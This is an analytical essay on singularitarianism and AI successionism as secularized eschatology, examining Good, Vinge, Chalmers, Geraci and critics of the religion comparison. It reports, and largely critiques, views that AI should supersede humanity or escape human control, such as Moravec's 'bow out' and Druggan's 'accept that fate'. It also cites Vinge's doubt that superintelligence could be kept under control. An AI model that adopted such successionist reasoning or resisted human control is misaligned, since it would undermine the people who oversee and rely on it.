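# Singularitarianism and AI successionism as secularized eschatology

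## The hopes in question and the religious terms applied to them

Singularitarianism is the belief that machines smarter than people are coming, usually soon, and will improve themselves so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. Singularitarians think people should prepare for this or work towards it. AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity. Neither view requires a belief in God, but many theologians and scholars of religion see in both an old religious doctrine about the end of history, now without God. The usual term for this is "secularized eschatology".

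### Four ideas that do not imply one another

Singularitarianism is an offshoot of transhumanism, the movement that holds that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity as a whole can transcend itself, with "man remaining man" (quoted in Hughes, 2012, *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*). The Extropians, a Californian group that formed in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More, dropped the requirement that man remain man and used the word for any philosophy that guides people towards a posthuman condition. The movement's friends and critics have been divided ever since over whether the resulting beings would still count as human.

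The singularity is harder to define because writers use the word in different senses. Chalmers (2010) sorts these by strength in *The Singularity*, from the loosest, ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, to the strictest, in which speed and intelligence increase to infinity. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, adopts an intermediate sense, in which machines design successively better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. Most comparisons with religion use this sense because it includes both an event to wait for and a being greater than ourselves. According to Hughes, only a minority of transhumanists share the Singularitarians' confidence that the singularity will happen by mid-century.

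Mind uploading means copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the person, or a copy, continues there. Chalmers uses the possibility of emulating a brain as a reason to expect human-level AI. If the brain is a machine, he argues, and people learn to simulate it closely enough, the simulation will behave intelligently. For many enthusiasts, though, the attraction is survival, which also requires the upload to be conscious and to be the same person as the original.

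AI successionism is the newest of the four terms. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel uses it for the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it is wrong to hold the machines down, even if the handover means human extinction. This is a strong version of the view. In the wider sense, a successionist can also be someone who thinks it would be no great loss if AI replaced humanity, without believing that anyone has a duty to bring that about.

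People often hold these ideas together, but a person can hold one without the others. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of the singularity, expected it and feared it. In his 1993 talk he listed human extinction among the possible results and said he would rather watch "from one thousand years remove". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a similar attitude in a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence and hoped it would be benevolent, but said this was "not my preferred outcome".

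Others want to be uploaded but do not want AI to push humanity aside. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this group because he has signed up with a company to have his brain digitized and has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Torres, a critic of both camps, distinguishes them by ancestry. One camp wants posthumans who are transformed versions of us, while the other would build new minds from scratch that displace us like an invasive species on an island. Torres also thinks this distinction matters less than it seems to, because digital posthumans would have no use for biological humans and would not keep them around for long. That is a prediction about what would follow from uploading, and a person can want to be uploaded while sincerely hoping that biological humans are not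 displaced.

Finally, some people welcome successors without hoping to join them. Torres (2026) recounts in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* that Michael Druggan, then an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote that if a worthy superintelligence took humanity apart for its atoms, we should "accept that fate". The roboticist Hans Moravec took a position between Druggan's and Altman's. In Hughes's account, Moravec expected our "robot children" to supersede the human race, with room for some of us to join them as uploads.

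The hope for personal immortality and the willingness to die for something better are both familiar from religious history, but they are different, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

The earliest use of "singularity" that historians of the idea cite is in Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. He mentions the conversation directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. His account of it does not mention intelligent machines. Alan Turing had come closer to the later idea in 1951, when he predicted that thinking machines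 would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) includes Turing's passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture for IBM's research centre. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand over every problem of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so he thought the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

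Good's better-known version appeared in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers and many others end the quotation there, but Good's sentence continues with the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The shortened quotation reads like a promise of deliverance because it omits a condition that somebody has to meet.

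Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, restored the proviso and doubted that anyone could meet it. He said such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Vinge gave four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might wake up, large networks might wake up together with their users, people might join so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The last two would enhance people themselves, so a singularity need not involve a successor. Once any such intelligence drives progress, it can produce still greater intelligence in less time, and old models of the future stop working. Vinge thought that competition between countries and companies would defeat any ban. If no singularity came, he wrote, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up.

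Chalmers stated the reasoning as a set of premises. In his terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
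4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a machine better than any that people can design, and so better than itself. The same holds for each later machine.

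A second argument concerns speed alone. If processing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the new processors, then the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years however many doublings it includes. Physics would stop the process somewhere, but Chalmers argues that the limit might not be anywhere near the human level.

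The third premise is the weak one, because a series of ever better machines can still level off. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the gains together never reach twice the first. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that research usually does have diminishing returns of this sort. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry added enough labour and money to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes faster and the remaining tenth does not, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Thorstad grants that machines might get somewhat past present knowledge, but objects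 to the claim that they will improve by many orders of magnitude. People near the laboratories still expect growth on that scale. In November 2026 Teslo found them discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as perhaps a few months off.

The argument contains no judgement of value, since AI++ could arrive and be a catastrophe. Getting from this argument to successionism requires a further premise, that a world controlled by such machines would be better than ours or at least no worse, and neither Good nor Vinge supplied it.

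### Eschatology, apocalypticism and millennialism

Eschatology is a doctrine of how history ends and what becomes of people and the world. Paul gives a brief one in his first letter to the Corinthians, where the last trumpet sounds, the dead rise imperishable and the living are changed "in the twinkling of an eye".

Apocalypticism is the belief that the present corrupt order will soon be swept away and replaced by a perfected one. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) describes a modern example. Hal Lindsey, a bestselling American evangelical, reckoned in 1970 that the end could come within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. Christ would lift believers into the air, an event known as the rapture. Seven years of tribulation would follow, and then Christ would return to destroy all enemies. In everyday English, "apocalyptic" just means disastrous. A forecast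 that robots will kill everyone is apocalyptic in that sense, but it isn't in the religious sense unless a perfected world follows.

Millennialism is the expectation of a coming age of peace, plenty and long life on earth, brought about by God or by people. The members of the Oneida community, a nineteenth-century American commune, believed that this age had already begun. Hughes writes that they gave up marriage and property, and arranged who should have children with whom in order to breed more perfect ones. Millennialism and apocalypticism are both kinds of eschatology, and they often occur together. Lindsey, for example, expected a thousand years of peace after the tribulation. They can also occur separately. Someone who expects steady scientific progress to end disease and poverty has a millennial hope, but does not expect a corrupt order to be swept away first.

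### Resemblance, function and descent

Calling the singularity a secularized eschatology makes at least one of three claims: that the hopes resemble religious ones, that they serve as a religion for the people who hold them, or that they descend from religion. Writers switch between these claims without noticing. The episode description for The Gray Area, a podcast on which Samuel discussed successionism, says the vision "borrow[s]" from old religious ideas about salvation, then calls AI a dangerous thing to worship. The first claim is about the vision's origins, while the second is about what people do now, whatever those origins are.

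The evidence for resemblance comes from comparing texts. Cole-Turner compares Lindsey with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known Singularitarian, and finds that both divide the future into distinct stages and expect the great change within a generation. But anyone free to choose which features to compare will find a likeness. An essay from the Social Science Research Council breaks the end-time scenario into steps, including a soiled present, a prophecy, a tribulation that only the worthy survive and a moment when humanity's existence is at stake. It gives an approaching asteroid as one example of that moment, and its template is broad enough to fit many disaster films. A fair comparison must also count differences. Hughes quotes a list of them, probably by a Singularitarian: humans cause the event, its outcome is uncertain, unbelievers suffer no revenge and insiders have no privilege.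 Hughes gives a reason to doubt the last item, since he finds that most Singularitarians expect to be among those lucky enough to merge with the machines.

A claim that a belief functions like a religion needs evidence about the people who hold it, such as whether it consoles them about death, gives them a purpose or helps them decide whom to trust. Interviews and observation can provide this evidence, but comparing doctrines cannot. Jan Kulveit makes a claim of this type in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that an ideology presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. If he is right, successionism would be doing something that religions have also done, and it could do this without containing any idea that resembles a Christian one.

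Showing that these hopes descend from religious ones takes historical evidence of who read what, who taught whom, and which phrases and assumptions passed from one writer to the next. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, explicitly claims descent when he says that what he calls Apocalyptic AI borrows its worldview directly from Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Resemblance alone cannot establish this. Vinge wrote that the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye", which is very nearly Paul's phrase but also an ordinary English idiom. Hughes points to a Buddhist text in which a future Buddha founds a kingdom without war or want and people live for 80,000 years. Jewish and Christian prophecies promise much the same combination of a just society and a better body. Hughes attributes the similarity to aspirations that many cultures share, and if he is right, a transhumanist might have arrived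 at the same hopes without inheriting them. Descent without much resemblance is also possible, because ideas change as people pass them on.

A successionist may argue that AIs could become our moral superiors and that we should therefore make way for them. The premises of this argument may be true or false even if one of the three claims is correct. Rejecting the argument because of its ancestry alone would be the genetic fallacy, which treats a belief's origin as enough to show that it is false. But origins do sometimes matter. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with whether it is true. If people found the case for AI successors convincing only because their culture had taught them to expect a perfected world after this one, they would have reason to re-examine that case. The question is whether resemblance, function or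 descent gives any reason to doubt the arguments for welcoming AI successors, or only describes where those arguments came from.

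## Geraci's comparison of AI futurism with ancient apocalypses

Geraci came to the subject by chance while planning a doctoral dissertation on religion, science and art. He needed a science and picked robotics because he thought robots were cool. He then found that roboticists were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead. In *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he recalled that their work was "the most religious things I had read".

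Geraci published the comparison as an article (Geraci, 2008) and then a book (Geraci, 2010), both called *Apocalyptic AI*. In a shorter paper, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), he asked how far the ideas had spread. He studies a small genre of popular science, not AI research as a whole. The genre's main texts are Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

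In the article, Geraci finds three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies so that they can live in it. In the book, he adds a dualistic view that divides the world into good and bad. The ancient writers saw the two sides as God and the forces of evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil, he argues, see them as mind and body. He also finds in both groups a conviction that the new world is bound to come.

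The elements depend on one another. Geraci told Broadband Breakfast for *AI Apocalypse?* that God promises a new world, and that to live there "you have to have a glorious new body". A book that contains all the elements therefore shares a line of reasoning with the apocalypses as well as some imagery.

### The present world, the new world and the new body

4 Ezra is a Jewish apocalypse that many Bibles print as part of 2 Esdras. It is ostensibly about the loss of the First Temple in Jerusalem, but the Posen Library's *Twenty-Four Books* dates it to the years after the destruction of the Second. In Bible Study Tools' *2 Esdras 7:50*, the narrator complains that "an evil heart" has "alienated us from God" and ruined almost everyone ever created. In Intertextual Bible's *2 Baruch*, a closely related work, the narrator Baruch stands by an oak and grieves over Zion while an army surrounds the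 city.

Moravec's complaint is about the human body and brain. In *Mind Children*, as Geraci quotes it, he called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. In *The Senses Have no Future* (Moravec, 1997), he added that our senses evolved for a wild world and are "increasingly liabilities" in a tame one. He came closer to Ezra's mood in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, where he wrote that our instincts suit tribal villages and that modern life has stretched human adaptability to the limit. But Ezra and Baruch mourn a ruined city, while nobody has wronged the people Moravec describes. The likeness here is thin, resting on a belief Moravec shares with the ancient writers that something is wrong with human life that ordinary effort cannot repair.

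The ancient apocalypses and the AI futurists resemble each other more closely when they describe the new world. An angel tells Ezra that God "has made not one world but two". According to TIPs' *Translation commentary on 2 Esdras 7:50*, the angel is responding to Ezra's worry that only a few people will be saved. Kurzweil expects this universe to become another kind of universe as its "dumb" matter turns into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Moravec wrote in *Robot* that machines spreading through space will leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Geraci also finds a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem replaces it. Moravec foresees a comfortable retirement for humanity, with robots doing the work, before a "Mind Fire" burns across the universe.

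Paul's promise that the dead will rise imperishable is the best-known passage on the new body, but 2 Baruch has a more striking one. Bombaxo's *On the Structure of 2 Baruch* outlines the book as saying that the dead first rise in their former bodies. At the judgement, the wicked then take horrible shapes and the righteous become like angels, "changed into every form they desire". Kurzweil offers nearly the same freedom in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he wrote that people in a virtual environment do not need real bodies because "a virtual body will do just fine". Moravec even expects a resurrection, in which minds with enough computing power simulate dead people so closely that the copies are as good as the originals. His view assumes that a person is a pattern in the brain and not a particular body.

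Paul and the writer of 2 Baruch, however, hoped for a better body, while Moravec and Kurzweil hope eventually to do without one. Geraci addresses this difference by arguing that an uploaded mind would still need a computer to house it. The mind would have a body purified of its humanness, in a phrase quoted in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (Ali, 2019). This stretches the word "purified", because the ancient writers wanted to be rid of sin and decay and did not consider being human an impurity.

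The comparison also explains less about AI successionism than about uploading. The apocalypses promise the righteous a place in the new world, and uploading promises people a place among the machines. In his synopsis, however, Moravec calls robots our "mind children", "built in our image and likeness", and writes that the future belongs to "wild" intelligences beyond our constraints. He concludes that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". "Image and likeness" comes from Genesis, where God makes human beings. Moravec gives people God's role as maker and then has them fade away. None of Geraci's three elements corresponds to the righteous giving up their place to something better.

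### The guarantee and the missing judgement

The ancient writers were certain because they believed God had settled the outcome in advance. In the translations at Bible Gateway, an angel tells Ezra that when God made the world and Adam, "he first prepared the judgment". Kurzweil relies instead on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Evolution, whether of organisms or of technology, speeds up, he says, because it uses the better ways of handling information produced at each stage to create the next. Hugo de Garis, another author in the genre, suggests that superintelligent machines may follow from the laws of physics. Moravec is a little more careful. He calls intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability" but, unlike Ezra's angel, allows for an exception by beginning the sentence with "Barring cataclysms".

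Geraci finds that the AI futurists consider the transition morally good as well as inevitable. But predicting that the machines will come does not show that their coming would be good, and the same is true of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Ezra's angel can give a reason to expect a good outcome, because a just God promised it. Geraci grants that almost all the AI futurists reject that God and that evolution takes God's role in their story. Cole-Turner also finds something like a god in Kurzweil, but it is a superhuman intelligence that the cosmic process has yet to produce, so it cannot have arranged for that process to end well.

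The apocalypses also differ from Moravec and Kurzweil on the human problem to be overcome, which is sin in the ancient texts and, for the modern writers, the fact that we learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. These bodily defects involve no guilt, so Moravec and Kurzweil have little use for a last judgement. When God takes the judgement seat in *2 Esdras 7*, "compassion shall pass away" and only judgement remains. Moravec expected bad behaviour to disappear because "antisocial software would sell poorly" and manufacturers would stop making it.

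This is a large omission, because apocalypses encouraged people in times of hardship or persecution, as Broadband Breakfast reports, and the punishment of the persecutors was presumably part of the comfort. The promises of Apocalyptic AI are close to those of the Jewish and Christian traditions on immortality and the new world but very different on justice, so Geraci's book goes too far in calling them "almost identical".

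### How Geraci chose the books

Geraci notes that some authors fit the genre poorly. Kevin Warwick expects everyone to become a cyborg by adding computers to the brain, so people would keep their bodies. David Levy does not say precisely whether people will upload their minds or become cyborgs, though Geraci finds him sympathetic to Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci still includes both men as supporting authors.

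Geraci is just as generous when he measures the genre's influence. He counts the novelist Charles Stross, who imagines selfish machines that use uploaded minds as currency, among those who spread Apocalyptic AI, because such stories make its promises familiar. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the singularity. Most contributors thought the singularity remote or impossible, but Geraci treats the report's publication as a sign of the movement's standing. If criticism and support both count as influence, only a lack of attention could count as evidence against it. Geraci did find some inattention at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked and where many people told him that they had never discussed these claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, only 30 per cent had read any of the books.

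A deeper problem is how Geraci defines the genre. He uses the name Apocalyptic AI for popular science that promises uploading and the resurrection of the dead, and he chose the name because of its parallels with apocalypses. Anyone who looks for apocalyptic parallels in books selected this way will find them. Geraci did discover that such books exist, that prominent technologists wrote them, and that the apocalyptic elements occur together in them.

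Geraci also claims more broadly that an apocalyptic theology prevails in recent popular books on robotics and AI. To test this, a researcher could choose books by an unrelated criterion, such as sales, list the elements of this theology in advance, and give the books to readers who did not know the hypothesis. It would count against the claim if the elements usually appeared separately, or if they appeared together just as often in popular books about medicine or space travel. It would also count against the claim if authors from cultures with little Jewish or Christian influence combined them equally often, though Geraci's contrast with Japan is some evidence that they do not. Otherwise he relied on close reading and interviews, which can show what particular people hope but not how common the hope is. He concedes that nobody studying ancient Christianity could have predicted the wish to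 upload minds into robots.

Geraci has established a resemblance between ancient apocalypses and the work of Moravec and Kurzweil, who supply all four connected elements. Four connected elements are harder to match by luck than a single image, though matches in general are easy to find afterwards. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, starts from the same hopes as Geraci but also likens fears of superintelligence to the coming of Gog and Magog, the enemies whose arrival precedes the redemption in Jewish thought. The same ancient literature can therefore be matched to both hope and dread. The blog Astral Codex Ten made a joke of the practice in *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025), a talk on forecasting AI from the Book of Revelation.

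Part of the resemblance is deliberate. Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that he thinks Moravec, who was not a Christian, deliberately used biblical allusions in *Robot*. Kurzweil has described his work as a "spiritual quest" and has spoken to Unitarian Universalist congregations. A writer can borrow phrases for effect without sharing the beliefs behind them, so a phrase such as "image and likeness" is weaker evidence than the order of the argument.

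Ali objects instead that Geraci compares ideas but neglects the people who held them and the people they feared. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks who "we" are. Medieval Christians saw real people as the enemy in their apocalypses. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, for example, identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem, as an Antichrist. Geraci mentions the Antichrist without asking whom Christians had in mind. The complaint is fair, because Geraci's list of elements has no place for a human enemy. Ali also suggests that Apocalyptic AI is a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for maintaining white dominance while others contest it. Ali's evidence is that the movement's members are overwhelmingly white, male and Western. That is evidence about who holds these hopes, but it does not show that they hold them in order to maintain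 white dominance.

### Kurzweil beside three evangelicals

Geraci also chose to use ancient texts for the comparison. Kurzweil's American readers were more likely to have read about Christian hopes in a bestseller than in 2 Baruch, so Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with three popular evangelical writers: Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren (*The Purpose Driven Life*) and Rob Bell (*Love Wins*).

| | Kurzweil | Lindsey | Warren | Bell |
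|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the change comes | Within a generation, in stages we can know | Within a generation, in stages we can know | Speculating on the date is futile | It has already begun |
| What changes | All matter becomes intelligent | Christ takes the galaxy's atoms apart and makes a new heaven and earth | People's characters, with the work completed in heaven | This world and people's hearts |
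| What causes it | Technology, then superhuman intelligence | God, against a powerful Satan | God | God, working from within creation |
| What people do | They start the process, then machines take over | They choose whether to believe | They prepare for eternity | They work as God's partners |

Kurzweil and Lindsey are very similar in the first two rows. Cole-Turner compares the rapture with a speculation Kurzweil discusses, in which advanced civilizations fill their region of space with intelligence and then leave the universe. In the last two rows they have little in common. Lindsey thinks technology only makes matters worse, and he gives people almost no part in events. Kurzweil is closer here to Bell, who gives people a share in the work and is just as confident that things will turn out well. Cole-Turner finds a secular counterpart to Lindsey's conflict between good and evil powers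 in Vinge's fears about superhuman intelligence, and a closer one in science fiction about superhuman civilizations at war.

Warren calls the believer "a work in progress", and the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom has used almost the same words about human nature. But Warren means that God is improving our characters, and he describes the wish to become a god as Satan's oldest temptation.

A comparison with late nineteenth-century liberal Protestantism would have given yet another result. According to Cole-Turner, theologians of that period believed in social and technological progress and largely ignored the end of history. Kurzweil combines their faith in progress with a timetable like Lindsey's, a combination that neither they nor Lindsey would have accepted.

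The comparison gives Geraci's thesis some support, since the most apocalyptic of the three evangelicals matches Kurzweil best on the stages and scale of the change. But Kurzweil and Lindsey differ most over what human beings contribute, which is not among Geraci's elements. That question matters a good deal for successionism, because people who believe they are bringing about the new world can be responsible for what it does to others.

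### Public debate and the welcome of machines

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argues that the religious claims in popular science books should be "open to public debate" because these books influence what people expect from robotics and which research they pay for. He does not conclude that Moravec and Kurzweil are wrong, and he wants this debate whether or not their predictions come true. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci says advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on the field. Singularity University, which uses Kurzweil's books as textbooks, opened on a NASA campus with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. These cases show that Kurzweil had access to powerful people, but not how much of the nanotechnology money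 depended on him, since Congress could have had ordinary economic reasons for spending it.

The argument for debate still holds despite that doubt, because it requires only some influence. If a forecast includes a view of what human life is for, the public can question that view even when the forecast is accurate. Geraci thinks there are probably better and worse religious viewpoints to take towards robots. He does not treat the religious content as a disgrace, and he praises the intellectual honesty of the writers who state their religious viewpoints openly.

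When Geraci doubts a prediction, his reasons are unrelated to its religious origins. In an interview with Hunger for Wholeness, he said he was "on the fence" about superintelligence and found universal abundance harder to believe in. Moravec had supposed that everyone would own shares in the robot companies and live on the income, but Geraci could not see why the inventor of a robot that can do everything would give the shares away.

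In 2024 Geraci argued that robots that equalled humans would take an interest in religion, as people do, and that we would recognize their equality partly by this interest. He thought it would be unconscionable to deny them independence, legal rights and dignity if we came to believe that they were conscious at a human level. He warned that people might deny that machines have an inner life when it suited them. Europeans in southern Africa had treated the Khoikhoi similarly, acknowledging that they had a religion when relations were peaceful and denying it when they wanted Khoikhoi land. Geraci also expected that churches that refused to baptize a family's robot might lose the family.

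Geraci's test is difficult to apply. He would look for robots that go beyond their programming and ask to join a congregation. He discounts the robot preacher at a temple in Kyoto, which describes itself as closer to Buddhahood than human beings are, because its makers programmed the words. But a system trained on human writing might ask to join because people in its training text do, and a congregation could not tell from the request alone whether a conscious being had made it.

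Geraci adds that human-equivalent robots may never exist, and he worries that any we do build will share our values too well and pursue power and profit. He would welcome robots as companions who live and worship alongside people, whereas Moravec advises humans to bow out. In his 2026 book, *Futureproofing Humanity*, Geraci calls for a "responsible myth" committed to "our shared human (and possibly posthuman) civilization", which allows for posthumans without implying that they should replace humans.

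## Whether a movement without God can count as a religion

Geraci's comparison concerned what Moravec and Kurzweil wrote, but he later made the broader claim that transhumanism is "a pervasive religious system in modern life". Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) quotes him in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* and makes a similar argument. The World Transhumanist Association, the movement's main membership body in the 2000s, called transhumanism "a philosophical and cultural movement, not a religion". The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what makes a movement a religion.

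### Three kinds of definition

The simplest definitions of religion require belief in supernatural beings. The Victorian philosopher James Martineau defined religion as belief in an ever-living God, "a divine Mind and Will ruling the universe". Hopkins (2005), in *Transcending the Animal*, finds that transhumanism does not fit this definition, because some transhumanists believe in God but transhumanism does not require them to. Jordan (2006), in *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion*, points out that transhumanists do expect "godlike" beings with the fullest powers that nature allows. But these would mostly be our own descendants or products, and at present nobody can pray to them or learn what they want. A wider definition by the philosopher Boris Rähme, quoted in *Transhumanist Religious Experience* (Horváth and Lovász 2026), also covers commitment to impersonal processes that have a moral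 purpose. Rähme still classes transhumanism as a secular ideology, though his definition might cover Kurzweil's belief that evolution is carrying the universe towards ever more sublime intelligence.

Other definitions are based on what a religion does for people. Jordan takes one from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who held that religion joins a picture of the world to a way of living in it. Transhumanism fits this kind of definition well. In its own FAQ, which Jordan quotes, the association conceded that transhumanism "might serve a few of the same functions" as religion, since it gives people direction, purpose and the hope of something greater than their present condition.

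Religion can also be defined by a set of overlapping features, none of them essential. Jordan lists nine: gods, sacred objects, rituals, a moral code with divine backing, religious feelings, prayer, a world view, a life organized around that view, and a group bound together by the other eight. He finds that transhumanism "little resembles a prototypical religion". It has no prayer, ritual or sacred objects, and its members form only a very loose society. Its nearest thing to a rite is cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, which needs a community and institutions to look after the bodies. Jordan wants transhumanists to found a religion, so he had reason to judge the movement's resemblance to one generously.

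We would not have learned much even from a high score. Jordan says English speakers decide whether something is a religion mainly by how much it resembles Christianity and a few other familiar faiths. A test based on features therefore measures resemblance, which Geraci had already found.

### The case for a secularist faith

Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, begins with almost the same list of features but then finds different ones in transhumanism: the pursuit of perfection, a concern to end poverty and sickness, a belief that the future will be better than the past, and a preoccupation with transcendence. Someone with no religion could have the first three, so they don't distinguish a religion from a secular reform movement.

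Her main argument, which does not depend on the list, is that transhumanism is a hybrid that restates religious themes in secular terms and also credits technology with the power to save. She divides the movement into people who want to enhance human beings now and people who look forward to immortality in computers. She calls the first strand "straightforwardly secular" and considers the second apocalyptic in mentality. By her account, then, the name "secularist faith" suits Singularitarians who hope to be uploaded much better than it suits someone who wants a drug to slow ageing. Rähme draws a similar line between "moderate" and "profuse" transhumanists.

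Julian Huxley provides the best support for the view that transhumanism can count as a religion. In 1927, thirty years before he proposed the word "transhumanism", he published *Religion without Revelation*. He rejected supernatural explanations, but he kept words such as "destiny" and "the sacred" and urged people to take control of evolution to realize the possibilities of the human mind. The man who named the movement had therefore wanted a religion without God, so the idea was not an invention of hostile critics. Some later AI enthusiasts have wanted one too, including the effective accelerationists, who favour building AI as fast as possible and have called their movement a "meta-religion". But most transhumanist organizations have declined to call themselves religions, and Huxley's wishes do not bind them.

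Amarnath Amarasingam argued in 2008 that futurology is a new religious movement, the scholars' term for the young religions that other people often call cults. On the criteria that Tirosh-Samuelson takes from him, such movements

- serve the needs of individual members;
- claim knowledge that was lost, suppressed or newly discovered;
- offer a more direct ecstatic experience than older religions do;
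- have a loose organization and no systematic approach to the wider society;
- centre on a charismatic leader and risk collapse when that leader dies or loses credit.

Kurzweil meets the criterion of charisma, and Tirosh-Samuelson says he cultivates a personal cult. The other criteria fit less well. Kurzweil publishes his graphs in bestsellers, so they are not secret knowledge, and he has lobbied Congress, which is a fairly systematic approach to the wider society. The movement also doesn't seem to depend on him. In Hughes's account, the largest Singularitarian organization in 2012 was the Singularity Institute, under the self-taught philosopher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a different programme. Horváth and Lovász add that an exclusive sect cannot also be a "technoreligion for the masses", a phrase of Geraci's that Tirosh-Samuelson quotes with approval. This objection is weaker, because a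 small sect can hope to convert everyone.

Horváth and Lovász think both sides have focused too much on doctrines and functions and neglected what transhumanists feel. They start from William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, who defined religion by the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in relation to whatever they consider divine. James listed four marks of mystical experience: it is hard to put into words, seems to reveal a truth, soon passes, and comes without being willed. He judged such experiences by their effects on a person's life, not by their causes. By that standard, even a drug or a virtual-reality headset might produce a valuable one.

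Horváth and Lovász take their evidence from the anthropologist Jon Bialecki's book on Mormon transhumanists. One of them recalled listening to the hum of the machines during an urgent medical procedure at a difficult birth, filled with gratitude because "the machines brought my son life". Horváth and Lovász find all of James's hallmarks in this account. The gratitude and passivity are plain, but the speaker had no trouble putting the experience into words and mentioned no hidden truth. The speaker also belonged to a group that already combines technology with belief in God. Showing that transhumanism itself produces religious experience would require similar accounts from atheists in the movement, and Horváth and Lovász agree that this research has still to be done.

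### What the members believe

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its roughly 5,000 members in 2007. Hughes, who ran the survey, reports that two-thirds of respondents called themselves atheist, agnostic, secular humanist or nontheist. The other third claimed some kind of religion or spirituality, including Christian (8 per cent), spiritual (5 per cent), Buddhist (4 per cent) and religious humanist (2 per cent). More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Ninety per cent denied that God has set clear limits on what people should do, and the same share said their idea of the meaning of life came from human responsibility and opportunity rather than revelation.

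More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human effort, so if the same people answered all the questions, most of the religious third must have expected this too. Their religion evidently did not lead them to wait for God to act. The survey is good evidence that most members do not have a religion in Martineau's sense, but it provides little evidence about whether transhumanism functions as a religion, since none of the reported questions covered whether people found comfort in it or guidance on how to live.

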